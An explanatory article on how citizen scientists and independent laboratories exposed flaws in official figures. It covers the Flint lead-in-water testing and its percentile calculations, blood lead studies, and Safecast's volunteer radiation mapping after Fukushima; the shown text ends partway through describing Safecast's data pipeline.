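# Citizen science and outside laboratory tests that exposed failures in official data

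## How is an official figure made, and what makes a test of it independent?

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or analyse data, with or without professional scientists. Outside testing is measurement by people who do not answer to the body whose figure they are checking, and it is called outside laboratory testing when a university or commercial laboratory does it. Residents and scientists have used both to check official figures on drinking water, air, soil and radiation, and in several places they have shown that a reassuring figure was wrong, incomplete or too coarse. Two of the best-known cases are in Flint, Michigan, and around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In Flint, residents and Virginia Tech tested tap water for lead in 2015. Around Fukushima Daiichi, a volunteer network named Safecast mapped radiation after the 2011 accident.

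An official figure is a measurement or summary that a public body, or a regulated body reporting to it, publishes to describe actual conditions. Regulated bodies supply a lot of environmental data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, relies on about 50,000 water systems to report the lead levels in their own drinking water, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. A system that reports too much lead has to take costly corrective steps and notify the public, so it has a reason to want a low figure.

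### The reporting chain

Once a year an American household receives a leaflet on water quality from its supplier. One line gives lead, perhaps as "6 parts per billion, no violation". Between the water in the town's pipes and that line lie five steps, which together make up the reporting chain:

1. The supplier chooses sites. Out of tens of thousands of kitchens in a mid-sized city it picks sixty.
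2. Someone fills a bottle at each of the sixty taps, and a laboratory analyses the water.
3. The supplier or the state excludes or corrects results, for instance because a bottle broke on the way or a house turned out to have new plumbing.
4. An official summarises the remaining results in one number.
5. The supplier publishes the number, to the state and then to its customers.

Households see only the last step in producing an official figure, the leaflet that reports it. A mistake made early in the process carries through to the leaflet, and good work later cannot undo it. For example, no statistical method can find the lead in a house that nobody sampled.

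### The Lead and Copper Rule in 2015

Lead usually gets into drinking water from pipes, solder and brass fittings after the water leaves the treatment plant, so two neighbours on the same water main can have very different amounts of lead in their water. Under the Lead and Copper Rule, which EPA issued in 1991, suppliers therefore test at the customers' taps where they expect the most lead.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) sets out the method, and its main provisions still applied in 2015. A supplier had to search building permits, plumbing codes and its own records for high-risk homes and draw up a sampling pool, the set of homes it would sample from. If the town had lead service lines (lead pipes that join a building to the water main), at least half of the samples had to come from homes with one. The rest came from homes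 with lead pipes indoors or lead solder on copper pipes. A supplier that could not find enough lead service lines had to sample every one it knew of.

Each sample was a first-draw sample, meaning the first litre from a cold kitchen or bathroom tap after the water had stood in the pipes for at least six hours. That litre is mostly water that stood in the household plumbing, where it had time to take up lead. Running the tap for a few minutes beforehand fills the bottle with fresher water from the street, which usually lowers the result.

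A supplier with more than 100,000 customers had to test 100 homes, one with 10,001 to 100,000 had to test 60, and the smallest suppliers had to test five. Most suppliers with good results could halve the number of homes and eventually test only once every three years.

The rule compares the 90th percentile, the value that nine tenths of the samples do not exceed, with the action level, which in 2015 was 15 parts per billion (0.015 milligrams per litre). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Lead and Copper* (1996) sets out the calculation. The results are numbered from lowest to highest, starting at one, and the number of samples is multiplied by 0.9. The result at that position in the list is the 90th percentile.

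Suppose that a village supplier with 400 customers tests ten homes, the standard number for its size, and finds the following values in parts per billion:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 18, 40

Ten times 0.9 is nine, and the ninth value is 18. That is above the action level of 15, so the village must inform the public and treat the water so that it corrodes the pipes less. If treatment fails, the village must replace lead service lines. The highest value does not affect the result, so the 90th percentile would still be 18 if the tenth home had 4,000 parts per billion instead of 40. Pieper, Martin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* that the rule is meant to detect contamination across a whole system and does not guarantee that any one tap is free of lead.

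EPA has revised the rule twice since Flint, in January 2021 (Federal Register, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, 2021) and in October 2024. The revised sampling text, in J. J. Keller's *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water*, drops the half-and-half pool. A supplier with lead service lines must now take all its samples from homes that have one, if it can find enough. The 2024 version also lowers the action level to 10 parts per billion and gives suppliers ten years to remove virtually all lead service lines, according to the consultancy CDM Smith. A trade association of water utilities has challenged that version. A federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, with the Trump administration and the environmental group NRDC both defending the rule, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

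### Four ways an official figure can fail

The village's ten numbers are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

Sometimes there is no current measurement behind an official figure. When rounds of testing are three years apart, a supplier does not have to take any lead samples between them. If it changes its water source or treatment during that time, the 2007 text requires it to notify the state in writing. The state may then order more tests but does not have to. Meanwhile, the last published figure stays on the record, even though it describes water the supplier no longer delivers.

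Sometimes officials measured the wrong places. If the village home that had 18 parts per billion were replaced with a newly built one that has 1, the ninth value in the list would become 9 and the village would pass, even though every sample was genuine and the laboratory made no error. Tests requested by worried customers could cause the same problem, because their homes may be low-risk ones that pull the percentile down. In *Lead and Copper Rule*, a memorandum to EPA's regional offices, Grumbles (2004) therefore told suppliers to leave these results out unless they could establish that the homes met the criteria for the pool. The supplier still has to pass the results to the state, and if many of them exceed the action level, the state should review both the corrosion treatment and the choice of homes.

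Officials sometimes removed inconvenient values. Removing the 40 from the village's results leaves nine samples. Nine times 0.9 is 8.1, so the village's figure becomes 9 parts per billion if 8.1 is rounded to the eighth place, or 9.9 if the figure is interpolated between the eighth and ninth values. Both are well under the limit. Removing one of the 1s instead would leave the village over the limit, because the eighth remaining value would be 18. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* explained how removing two of Flint's 71 samples took the city's figure from above the limit to below it.

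The rule was meant to prevent this. A state could invalidate a sample on only four grounds: the laboratory had made an error in the analysis, the home did not meet the criteria for the pool, the bottle had been damaged in transit, or there was substantial reason to suspect tampering. It had to give its reasons in writing. A supplier could retest a home with a high result, but it had to count both results and could not average them or replace one with the other. Grumbles also noted that some utilities had asked for samples to be removed because they thought a householder had used the wrong tap. He was concerned that people tend to look for sampling errors only when a result is high, though a householder who flushes the line first produces a falsely low result. Even if there is a good reason for each removal, checking only the high results lowers the overall figure.

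A reported figure can also change without anyone removing a sample. Tihitina Andarge, David Keiser and two other economists examined what water systems reported from 2011 to 2020. They found that before 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems reported a value rounded exactly to a federal threshold, more than would be likely by chance. UMass Amherst notes that the economists do not allege deliberate fraud.

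Sometimes officials withheld the results or explained them badly. State health officials in Mississippi found elevated lead in the water of Jackson, the state capital, in 2015 and kept silent about it for six months, according to Grist reporting retold in Mother Jones' *You don't have a right to safe drinking water, US court rules* (2026). Residents later sued the city, alleging that it had knowingly let them drink contaminated water. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, and the judge wrote that there is no "constitutional right to truthful information from officials during a public health crisis". In such cases the measurements may be sound, but the people who drink the water do not have them.

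Officials can explain a figure wrongly without wanting to hide anything. A deputy director of Michigan's environment department told a reporter that the 90th percentile is found by dropping the highest tenth of the samples and averaging the rest. Michigan Public found no such instruction in state or federal rules. His method gives about 5 parts per billion for the village, but the correct figure is 18.

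### Four kinds of independence

A test can be independent of the official body in its choice of sites, its instrument and laboratory, its analysis, and its publication. Many tests are independent in only some of these respects, and it matters which ones, because each kind of independence guards against a different failure.

The rule lets a resident fill a sample bottle from the supplier's kit if the supplier has instructed her, and the supplier may not then challenge the result by claiming that she collected the water badly. She is taking part in citizen science in the sense that she collects data. But the supplier chose her home, sends the bottle to a laboratory, calculates the percentile and reports it, so her work is part of the official process, not an independent check on it. If she asks the supplier to test her tap, she chooses the site, but the supplier still controls everything else.

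The economists who studied rounding and the journalists who recalculated Flint's percentile were independent only in analysis and publication, because they worked from samples that others had chosen and measured. Such work is cheap and good at exposing missing values and odd arithmetic, as long as officials release the individual results, not just the summary. It cannot reveal lead at taps outside the official sample, so someone has to test those taps separately.

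Flint's residents and Virginia Tech did so in a project that combined citizen science with outside laboratory testing. According to Pieper and colleagues, the university made up kits with bottles and instructions, and a team of residents advertised them, handed them out around the city and delivered them to people without transport. Householders let their water stand for at least six hours before filling the bottles. The university's scientists then acidified the water, measured its metals with a mass spectrometer, and checked the instrument by running blanks and samples of known concentration every 10 to 15 samples. A laboratory in another state would have struggled to collect standing water from so many homes without the residents, who had no mass spectrometer of their own. The test was independent of the city and the state in all four respects. LeeAnne Walters, who led the residents' team,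 is a co-author of the journal article, which gives her affiliation as "Citizen Scientist".

Free choice of sites can lead to self-selection, the bias that arises when the people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. Households with brown or foul-smelling water may be keener to join, which could push the results up. But the Flint team handed out its kits without knowing which homes had lead service lines, and too few such homes would pull the results down. Its sample was therefore not the sampling pool that the rule prescribes. Only samples from that pool count towards the official 90th percentile, so outside results are excluded. They can still contradict the official figure, and officials then have to decide how to respond.

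### From counts to a dose rate

An independent measurement can still be inaccurate, because the outsider's instrument can be wrong. This matters especially with radiation, where a volunteer can own all the equipment and read a number directly from the screen.

A Geiger counter contains a sealed tube of gas with a high voltage between its wall and a wire down the middle. When a particle or gamma ray from a decaying atom passes through, it can knock electrons off some of the gas atoms. The voltage pulls these electrons towards the wire, and they knock loose many more on the way, producing a pulse of current. The device counts these pulses, usually per minute. Weak and strong rays produce pulses of the same size, so the count measures how many rays the tube detected, not how much energy they carried.

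Harm to the body depends on energy, however. The sievert, the unit of radiation dose, expresses the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, weighted for how much damage that kind of radiation does. The dose rate is the dose received per hour at a place, usually in microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) per hour. To get from counts to a dose rate, a laboratory places the counter in a field of known strength, often gamma rays from caesium-137, and notes how fast it counts. If a counter gives 300 counts per minute at 1 microsievert per hour, then 60 counts per minute mean 0.2 microsieverts per hour:

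dose rate = counts per minute ÷ 300

The factor of 300 is an example, since each type of tube has its own. Each factor also holds only for radiation like that used in the calibration. Beta particles from contaminated dust close to a thin-windowed tube add counts, so the screen shows a higher dose rate than the body as a whole receives. A volunteer who has bought her own counter therefore still depends on whoever calibrated it.

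Chance also adds error, because atoms decay at random. A count of N typically differs from the true average by about the square root of N. After one minute and 60 counts, the uncertainty is about 8 counts, or 13%; after ten minutes and 600 counts, it is about 24, or 4%. A short reading at a low radiation level can easily look like a rise or fall when nothing has changed. Height also matters, because a counter lying on contaminated soil generally reads higher than one held a metre above it. An official post and a volunteer can therefore report different dose rates for the same garden even when both instruments work properly.

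## How did Flint residents and Virginia Tech show that the official lead figures were wrong?

Flint's official lead figure for the first half of 2015 was 11 parts per billion, under the action level of 15. That August, residents filled bottles at their own taps, and Virginia Tech's laboratory found a 90th percentile of 26.8 parts per billion across 268 homes. Residents, reporters and the university's scientists also obtained the city's testing records and worked out why its figure was so low. The state had told the city to drop two high results, and very few of the homes the city tested had lead service lines.

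### The switch to the Flint River

For more than 45 years Flint bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. Detroit added orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor that reacts with lead to form a poorly soluble layer inside the pipe, which keeps the water off the metal. By 2011 Flint's government was bankrupt, and to balance its budget Michigan's governor appointed the first of several emergency managers (Trejo, Yeomans-Maldonado and Jacob, *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes*, 2024). To save money, the city stopped buying from Detroit and drew on the Flint River until a new pipeline from Lake Huron could open. *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* (Langkjær-Bain, 2017) puts the expected saving at about $5 million over two years.

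River water reached homes on 25 April 2014 without orthophosphate or any other corrosion inhibitor. It was already more corrosive than the lake water, and Pieper and colleagues describe how the treatment plant made it worse. To deal with a breach of the limits on disinfection by-products, the operators switched from a sulphate to a chloride to clump dirt together for removal. The ratio of chloride to sulphate in the water rose from 0.45 to 2.04. Above about 0.5, lead sometimes corrodes faster where it touches another metal, as solder does on a copper pipe. The old protective layers inside the pipes began to break up. Flint had about 15,000 service lines containing lead, by Michigan Public's count.

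Residents complained about the water's colour, taste and smell almost at once. City and state officials insisted that it was safe, and the mayor drank it on local television. The city tested 100 homes in the second half of 2014 and reported a 90th percentile lead level of 6 parts per billion. It reported 11 parts per billion for the first half of 2015.

### One home and a memo

LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four, had orange tap water. Her preschool twins broke out in rashes, and one of them stopped growing. Iron caused the color, but a city employee also found lead in two samples of her water, at 104 and 397 parts per billion. Officials told her to stop drinking the water and blamed the pipes in her house for the lead, although those pipes were plastic.

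Miguel Del Toral, a water expert at EPA's regional office in Chicago, inspected the house for sources of lead and helped put Walters in touch with Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer at Virginia Tech who had spent years investigating lead in the water of Washington, DC. In April 2015 Edwards taught her by phone how to take samples, and she sent him 30. They contained between 217 and 13,200 parts per billion of lead, with an average of about 2,000, according to Virginia Tech Magazine, the university's own publication. Water counts as hazardous waste at 5,000. The results varied sixty-fold because much of the lead was not dissolved but in flakes of rust coming off old lead and galvanised iron pipe, which any given bottle might or might not catch.

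In a June 2015 memo, Del Toral wrote that other homes were probably at risk too, because Flint had many lead service lines and nobody was treating the water to protect them. He also objected to how the city told residents to prepare their taps before sampling. A more senior EPA official tried to suppress the memo, according to Virginia Tech Magazine, but the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan reported its contents in July. Brad Wurfel, spokesman for the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, which oversaw Flint's testing, dismissed the memo as the work of a "rogue employee". He said that Walters's house was an outlier and that people in Flint could "relax".

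Wurfel had a point about the house. The ACLU of Michigan acknowledged that nobody had found lead anywhere near 13,200 parts per billion in another Flint home. Del Toral's argument about the rest of the city was a prediction based on chemistry, and testing it required water samples from many more homes.

### Three hundred kits

Virginia Tech hoped to get water from at least 75 homes and made up 300 kits for Walters's team to hand out. Each kit held three bottles, which the householder filled from one tap after the usual six hours' standing:

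1. The first-draw litre, at normal flow.
2. Half a litre, after running the tap for 45 seconds.
3. An eighth of a litre, after running it for another two minutes.

The later bottles held water from further back in the pipes. The team used them to check whether lead was also coming from outside the house and whether running the tap before drinking gave any protection.

Residents expected officials to accuse them of tampering, so they devised a procedure in which each householder sealed and signed the kit. The laboratory could then see whether anyone had opened it on the way. Scientists at Virginia Tech left the acidified water for at least 16 hours before analysing it so that lead particles could dissolve. They reported lead down to 1 part per billion and also tested blanks, which should contain no lead and would have revealed contamination in the laboratory.

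The residents returned 277 of the 300 kits. The scientists excluded samples from homes that were not on Flint's water system, which they identified by address and by the other substances in the water, and kept 268 valid samples. The city had collected only 71 samples from its own customers that spring.

*Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (Edwards, Roy and Rhoads, 2015) gave the first results in early September, when 252 samples had come in. The researchers had decided beforehand that the city had a serious problem if more than 10% of homes exceeded 5 parts per billion, a third of the action level. They set the threshold this low to allow for having too few homes with lead pipes. The survey found 40.1%. Forty-two of the 252 homes, or 16.7%, exceeded the action level itself. The 90th percentile was 25.2 parts per billion, which is the source of the figure of about 25 sometimes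 given for this survey. The researchers pointed out that their conclusion would stand even if all 48 outstanding kits came back free of lead. This is correct, since 42 homes out of 300 is still 14%.

The final results from 268 homes, as Pieper and colleagues later reported them, were slightly worse:

| Lead in parts per billion | First litre | After 45 seconds | After 2 more minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
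| Homes with 1 or more | 85% | 59% | 47% |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.4 | below 1 |
| 90th percentile | 26.8 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| Homes above 15 | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| Highest value | 158 | 1,051 | 94.5 |

Running the tap helped in most homes, but in 13% of them the second bottle held more lead than the first. The highest value in the whole survey, 1,051, came from a tap that had already run for 45 seconds. All five main postal areas were over the action level, with 90th percentiles ranging from 16.5 to 33.2.

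Edwards's team also released the individual results in *Lead results from Tap Water Sampling in Flint, MI* (2015), so anyone who doubted the percentile could recalculate it. The release included a comparison for selected homes that both the university and the state had sampled.

Wurfel told the *Flint Journal* that the problem was the number of older homes with lead pipes and connections, not the water source or the treatment plant. He called lead and copper "home plumbing problems that no water source can eliminate entirely". The lead did come from pipes and fittings, but how much of it gets into the water depends on how corrosive the water is, which the supplier controls. Virginia Tech replied that it was also finding very high lead in homes with modern, lead-free plumbing.

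The city had added no detectable orthophosphate for more than 15 months, yet 99% of the first-draw samples contained phosphate, and samples with more phosphate and more iron tended to contain more lead. Pieper and colleagues concluded that the phosphate was left over from when the city used Detroit water and was coming off the pipe walls along with the lead. That supports Del Toral's explanation over Wurfel's, though a one-month survey alone could not show how much lead was in the water before the switch.

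### How 71 results became 11 parts per billion

If the volunteers were right, the city's test should have found even more lead, because suppliers must sample the homes at highest risk under the rule. The ACLU of Michigan used public-records requests to find out what had happened. It was not a neutral party, since it had helped to organise the residents' sampling, but it could quote the officials' own documents.

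On 25 June 2015, five days before the end of the sampling period, a state official warned Flint's utilities administrator by email that the first 39 results put the city over the action level (AL) for lead. The official hoped that the city had another 61 samples on the way and that these would "be below the AL". Only 32 more arrived, and the state then decided that Flint needed 60 samples, not 100, because recent estimates put its population below 100,000.

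The late samples were low in lead. Seven came from homes close together on Flushing Road, and none of those exceeded 6 parts per billion. The city had replaced a long section of water main there in 2007, and Edwards noted that utilities often replace lead service lines at the same time, so sampling on that street would suit anyone who wanted to avoid finding lead. The documents do not prove that the street was chosen for this reason.

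SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis*, an analysis from the statistics-software company, lists all 71 results. Thirteen had no detectable lead, and 56 of the 71 were at 7 parts per billion or less. The remaining fifteen, which occupy places 57 to 71 in the ordered list, were:

8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 13, 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 43, 43, 104

Multiplying 71 by 0.9 gives 63.9, which rounds to 64. The 64th-lowest value was 18 parts per billion, so Flint was over the limit of 15. Eight of the 71 homes (11.3%) were above 15 parts per billion.

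The state told the city to remove the 20 and the 104. That left 69 results, and 69 times 0.9 is 62.1. The 62nd value is 11, the figure Flint reported. Some later accounts give 12 or 13 for the same 69 results because they interpolate between the 62nd and 63rd values or round up to the 63rd. All of these methods put the city under 15.

The sample with 104 parts per billion of lead came from Walters's kitchen. In an August 2015 email, the department said her house did not qualify as a high-risk home because it had a water filter. Walters said the filter had been disabled before the test, on the city's instructions. Even if the filter had been working, 104 parts per billion would have been a reason to investigate further, because filters remove lead. The department rejected the sample with 20 parts per billion because it came from a business. It denied altering the test to keep the city under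 the limit.

Removing the business sample alone would have been enough for Flint to pass, regardless of who was right about Walters's filter. That would have left 70 samples, and under the rule's method the result is the 63rd value (70 × 0.9), which was 13. Michigan Public calculated that dropping only one of the high results would have left Flint at 15.5, still over the limit, but that figure is the midpoint between the 63rd and 64th values, 13 and 18.

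The result depended on one bottle, so it offered little reassurance. SAS calculated a 95% confidence interval for the 90th percentile of the 69 remaining samples, a range of values reasonably compatible with so few results. The interval ran from 8 to 43 parts per billion, so the data could not rule out that Flint was well over the limit, even after the exclusions. The rule makes no allowance for this uncertainty.

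### The wrong taps and the wrong homes

The 71 results probably understated the problem even before anyone removed any of them. The city told householders to run the cold tap for at least five minutes, then let the water stand for six hours. Running the tap first, called pre-flushing, clears out water that has spent a long time in the lead service line and some loose particles. The rule did not forbid pre-flushing, but Del Toral argued in his memo that it defeated the rule's purpose. The city also supplied bottles with such narrow necks that people had to fill them at a trickle, and slow water dislodges less lead.

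It is hard to say how much difference pre-flushing made. A 2013 Chicago study co-authored by Del Toral found lower lead at most sites after pre-flushing, but the differences were not statistically significant. New York City used to flush school taps for two hours the night before a test. Langkjær-Bain reports that when the city stopped doing this, about nine times as many taps exceeded 15 parts per billion. In Flint, Edwards compared the two methods in 20 homes that the city had already tested and found significantly less lead with the city's method.

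The choice of homes mattered more. At least half of Flint's samples should have come from homes with lead service lines. The city certified to the state that every home it tested had one, but it could not produce records to support this, and officials later admitted they did not know which homes had lead lines. Pieper and colleagues looked up the homes the city had tested in a database of service lines, which the University of Michigan-Flint built in 2016 from the city's old records. They found lead service lines at only seven of the 69 homes in the 2015 sample and nine of the 96 that they could trace from 2014.

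The city had also failed to retest the homes where it had found lead. Only 13 of the 71 homes had been tested in the previous round, and all 13 had low results then. The highest result in 2014, 37 parts per billion, came from Andrew Armstrong's home. The city did not retest his water, and he told the ACLU of Michigan that he first heard about the result from Edwards.

Given this sample, the two exclusions look one-sided. The department removed Walters's home and the business, saying they did not meet the criteria for the sampling pool. Applying the same criteria to the other 69 addresses would have left it with no valid official test. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which the governor set up, concluded that the department had "misinterpreted" the Lead and Copper Rule and that this had prolonged residents' exposure by months.

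Pieper and colleagues then estimated what a lawful test would have found. In the database, 140 of the volunteers' homes had copper service lines, 44 had galvanised iron, 32 had lines wholly or partly of lead, and 51 had lines of unknown material; one home fell outside the area covered. Only 12% of the volunteers' sample had lead lines, close to the share in the official sample. Pieper and colleagues took all 32 homes with lead lines, added 32 chosen at random from those with copper or galvanised iron, and calculated the 90th percentile. They repeated this ten times with a different random half. The average was 31.7 parts per billion, more than twice the action level and nearly three times the city's figure. When they drew pools of 64 homes with copper lines only, the average was 10.7, almost exactly what Flint had reported.

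To see how far the pool alone could move the figure, they also drew small pools of 30 homes from the August 2015 results and varied the share with lead lines:

| Share of homes with lead service lines | Average 90th percentile (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.2 |
| 50% | 31.2 |
| 100% | 68.4 |

The water and the laboratory were the same in every case, so a supplier could report any of these figures for the same city in the same month, depending on which homes it sampled. Even the pools without lead lines averaged more than 15, because other plumbing also released lead.

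These reconstructions are approximate, because the database was right about the service line in only an estimated 82% of cases. Pieper and colleagues' margin of ±4.3 on the 31.7 figure also understates the uncertainty, since all ten pools include the same 32 lead-line homes and differ only in the other half. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact value. The volunteers' unadjusted figure of 26.8 was already well over the limit, even though their sample had far fewer lead lines than the rule required.

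### Lead in children's blood

The water survey had no measurements from before April 2014, so officials could say that old pipes had always shed this much lead. It also measured the lead in tap water, but not how much people had swallowed. Blood tests could help fill both gaps because doctors had been testing Flint's young children for lead for years, for reasons unrelated to the river.

In August 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Hurley Children's Hospital in Flint, reviewed the lead tests of 1,750 children, according to Virginia Tech News. *Elevated blood lead levels in children* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016) compared children under five in 2013 with children under five in 2015. The share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, then the national reference level, rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. In neighbourhoods with more lead in the water, it rose from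 4% to 10.6%.

Hanna-Attisha announced her findings before peer review was complete. State officials called her science faulty and accused her of causing hysteria. She had asked the state health department for its larger set of blood tests but never received it. A few days after her press conference, someone in the department wrote a memo asking staff to show that the blood levels were "not out of the ordinary". After its own epidemiologists analysed its data, the department publicly agreed with her.

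She and other experts later mapped the results in more detail. Michigan Public's *Doctor* (2015) reported that December that the children with the highest blood lead lived in the areas with the most lead in the tap water. This overlap was harder to dismiss than either set of results alone. Self-selection might have skewed the water samples, but the volunteers had no influence on whose blood the hospital tested, and the hospital's laboratory had nothing to do with the water samples.

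The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention checked the finding with state records covering 7,306 children under six. *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016) divided the tests into four periods. Lead levels were raised in 3.1% of tests in the year before the switch and in 5.0% from the switch until early January 2015. The share then fell to 3.9% while the city was still using river water, and to 1.4% in the five months after it stopped.

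The drop to 3.9% came before officials had told anyone to avoid the water because of lead. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people were already drinking less tap water because of an unrelated notice about disinfection by-products, which the city issued on 2 January 2015. The fall to 1.4% is less impressive than it looks, because more than three quarters of the tests in the last period took place in winter, when children's blood lead is usually lower, and some families were still drinking bottled water. After adjusting for age and season, Kennedy and colleagues could not distinguish the last period from the year before the switch. The early rise remained after adjustment, with the odds of a raised result 46% higher than before the switch (95% confidence interval 6% to 101%).

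The share of children above a threshold can double without the average child's lead doubling, because a small average rise can push many children who were just under 5 micrograms per decilitre over it. Trejo and colleagues prefer an estimate from earlier research that the crisis raised children's blood lead by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre on average, from about 2.5, which is similar to the ordinary difference between winter and summer in Flint. Some children had much larger increases. The rise also interrupted a long decline. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* puts the share of Flint's children under six with raised levels at 5.42% in 2011 and 1.85% in 2019, so the peak during the crisis was roughly a return to the level of a few years earlier.

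Others think that blood tests missed much of the exposure. Lead stays in the blood for only a short time, so a test months later may find little of it. Babies fed on formula mixed with tap water probably drank the most lead for their size, but doctors mostly test children at one and two years old, and Kennedy and colleagues had few results for infants. In *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)*, Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024) consider routine screening a poor indicator of exposure through water for these reasons, and they set out to measure lead in the milk teeth of children who lived in Flint at the time. The size of the average rise is therefore still in dispute, but the water and blood studies both indicate a rise, which was enough to contradict the claim that nothing was wrong.

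### When the figures came to agree

On 16 October 2015, almost 18 months after the switch, Flint went back to Detroit's water. In December the city began adding extra orthophosphate at its own plant, and in January 2016 the governor declared a state of emergency. Lead remained in the water after the source changed because the damaged layers inside the pipes needed time to wash out or form again. In May 2016 officials encouraged residents to run the bath tap at full flow for five minutes a day for two weeks to clear the loose material.

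Virginia Tech and the residents kept testing, and 156 households took part in all of the first four rounds. The 90th percentile for lead in their water fell from 28.0 parts per billion in August 2015 to 22.4 in March 2016, 13.6 in July and 8.4 in November. In March, five months after Flint returned to Detroit's water, the 90th percentile was still well above the action level, and the median in homes with lead service lines had barely changed.

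In August 2017 the volunteers' figure was 7.9. The state's two figures for that year were 7 and 6, and by then the city was using a lawful sampling pool. Pieper and colleagues recalculated their 2017 results for a pool in which half the homes had lead lines and got 10.7, somewhat higher than the official figures but still under the action level of 15. The two sides now agreed that Flint was below that level, though not on the exact amount of lead. Some activists attacked the team for reporting the improvement, as officials had attacked it for reporting the problem. The team's willingness to publish both findings makes it less likely that its 2015 result came from a method that always finds too much lead.

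Official testing has also become stricter. *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026), a release from EGLE, the successor to the Department of Environmental Quality, gives a 90th percentile lead level of 6 parts per billion for the second half of 2025, up from 3 in the first half. The department attributed the rise partly to testing more business sites, where water may stand longer in older plumbing, so the choice of sites still affects the result.

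EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026) gives the latest official result, for January to June 2026, as 3 parts per billion. The city now tests both the first and the fifth litre from each tap and counts whichever is higher. Of the 61 sites in that round, 48 had lead service lines, compared with seven of 69 in 2015. On 31 July 2026 workers removed the last known lead line in use, after the city had dug and checked service lines at almost 32,000 properties and replaced about 11,600 lines.

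## What did volunteers find when they mapped radiation after Fukushima?

In March 2011, officials in Fukushima Prefecture had very few local radiation figures to publish, whereas officials in Flint published a wrong one. Many people in the prefecture had no figures to use when deciding whether to leave home. Volunteers who drove around with Geiger counters on their cars found large differences between neighbouring streets, which the official city averages had hidden. They did not find that officials had falsified readings. Pieter Franken, a founder of Safecast, says its data mostly corroborate official measurements (Hussein, 2018, *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima*).

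### One working post out of 24

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its operator, TEPCO, could no longer cool the reactors properly. Three reactor cores were damaged within four days, and on 15 March a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

Fukushima Prefecture had 24 fixed posts for measuring radiation, but only one still worked after some washed away and others lost their connection, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) by NAIIC, an inquiry that Japan's parliament set up. Faults in the telephone network kept the prefecture from using its mobile posts until 15 March, and its one monitoring vehicle had no fuel.

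The government also had a forecasting system called SPEEDI, meant to predict where radioactive material would spread. It relied on a second system for data on how much material was escaping, but officials could not retrieve those data. They released SPEEDI results on 23 March, and it then became known that some areas within 30 kilometres of the plant had high radiation. The government took another month to evacuate those areas.

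In the meantime, the government had drawn the evacuation zone as a circle, widening its radius from 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20 in about a day. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. But wind and rain spread fallout in irregular patterns. Altogether, 146,520 people left under government orders. Some of them moved to places with high radiation because nobody had given them the readings, and they heard nothing further until April.

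It is disputed whether releasing the SPEEDI forecasts earlier would have helped. In July 2012 the education and science ministry, which ran the system, defended its decision to withhold them. The Japan Times (2012) complained in an editorial that the ministry's own investigation could not establish whether officials had discussed releasing them for the evacuation. NAIIC judged that, without emissions data, the forecasts were not accurate enough for drawing evacuation zones. It also found that the public had confused them with a later estimate of the plume, which the Nuclear Safety Commission had worked out backwards from monitoring data. People wrongly believed that the government had withheld this estimate. Still, the forecasts might have shown people which direction to avoid.

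Officials and TEPCO did withhold other information. Radiation rose at the plant's entrance between 19:00 and 21:00 on 14 March. TEPCO issued a press release at 23:00 about pumping seawater into a reactor but did not disclose the rise. The government's chief spokesman repeatedly said that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health, and NAIIC found that the government never followed up with evidence.

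When officials did publish readings, they often gave one average for an entire city, according to Sean Bonner, another Safecast founder, in YES! Magazine's *Measuring Fukushima's Impact*. An average is a poor guide to fallout, as the government's later survey of 2,180 places in and near the prefecture shows. *Spatiotemporal association of low birth weight with Cs-137 deposition*, an epidemiological article, gives a range of 0.04 to 54.8 microsieverts per hour, with a mean of 1.26 and a median of 0.40. A few very contaminated places pulled the mean up to about three times the median, so it was far too high for most places and more than 40 times too low for the worst one.

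### A Geiger counter on a car window

Bonner and Joi Ito were organising a technology conference in Tokyo for mid-April 2011 when the earthquake struck, and Ito introduced Bonner to Franken. They changed the theme of the conference to how its guests could help. Guests who flew in drew up a plan that week, Bonner (2026) recalls in *Safecast*. The group first meant to gather existing radiation readings on one website but found too few official ones, The Japan Times reports, so members attached a homemade Geiger counter to the side of a car and drove around Fukushima. Franken compared the idea to Google's Street View cars, which photograph the roads they drive along.

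The first devices, called bGeigies, were the size of a suitcase. In 2013 Safecast introduced the bGeigie Nano, a smaller and cheaper version that volunteers buy as a kit and solder together themselves. Readings reach the map in several steps:

1. The volunteer straps the device to a car window or carries it by hand. It counts radiation for five seconds at a time and saves each count to a memory card with the time and GPS position.
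2. The volunteer uploads the file. Safecast's staff check anomalies, and software filters out implausible values and any that staff have blacklisted.
3. The software converts counts per minute to a dose rate.
4. It divides the map into cells about 19 metres across. For each cell, it averages the readings from the 270 days up to the most recent one.
5. Safecast releases the data into the public domain, so anyone may use them without asking.

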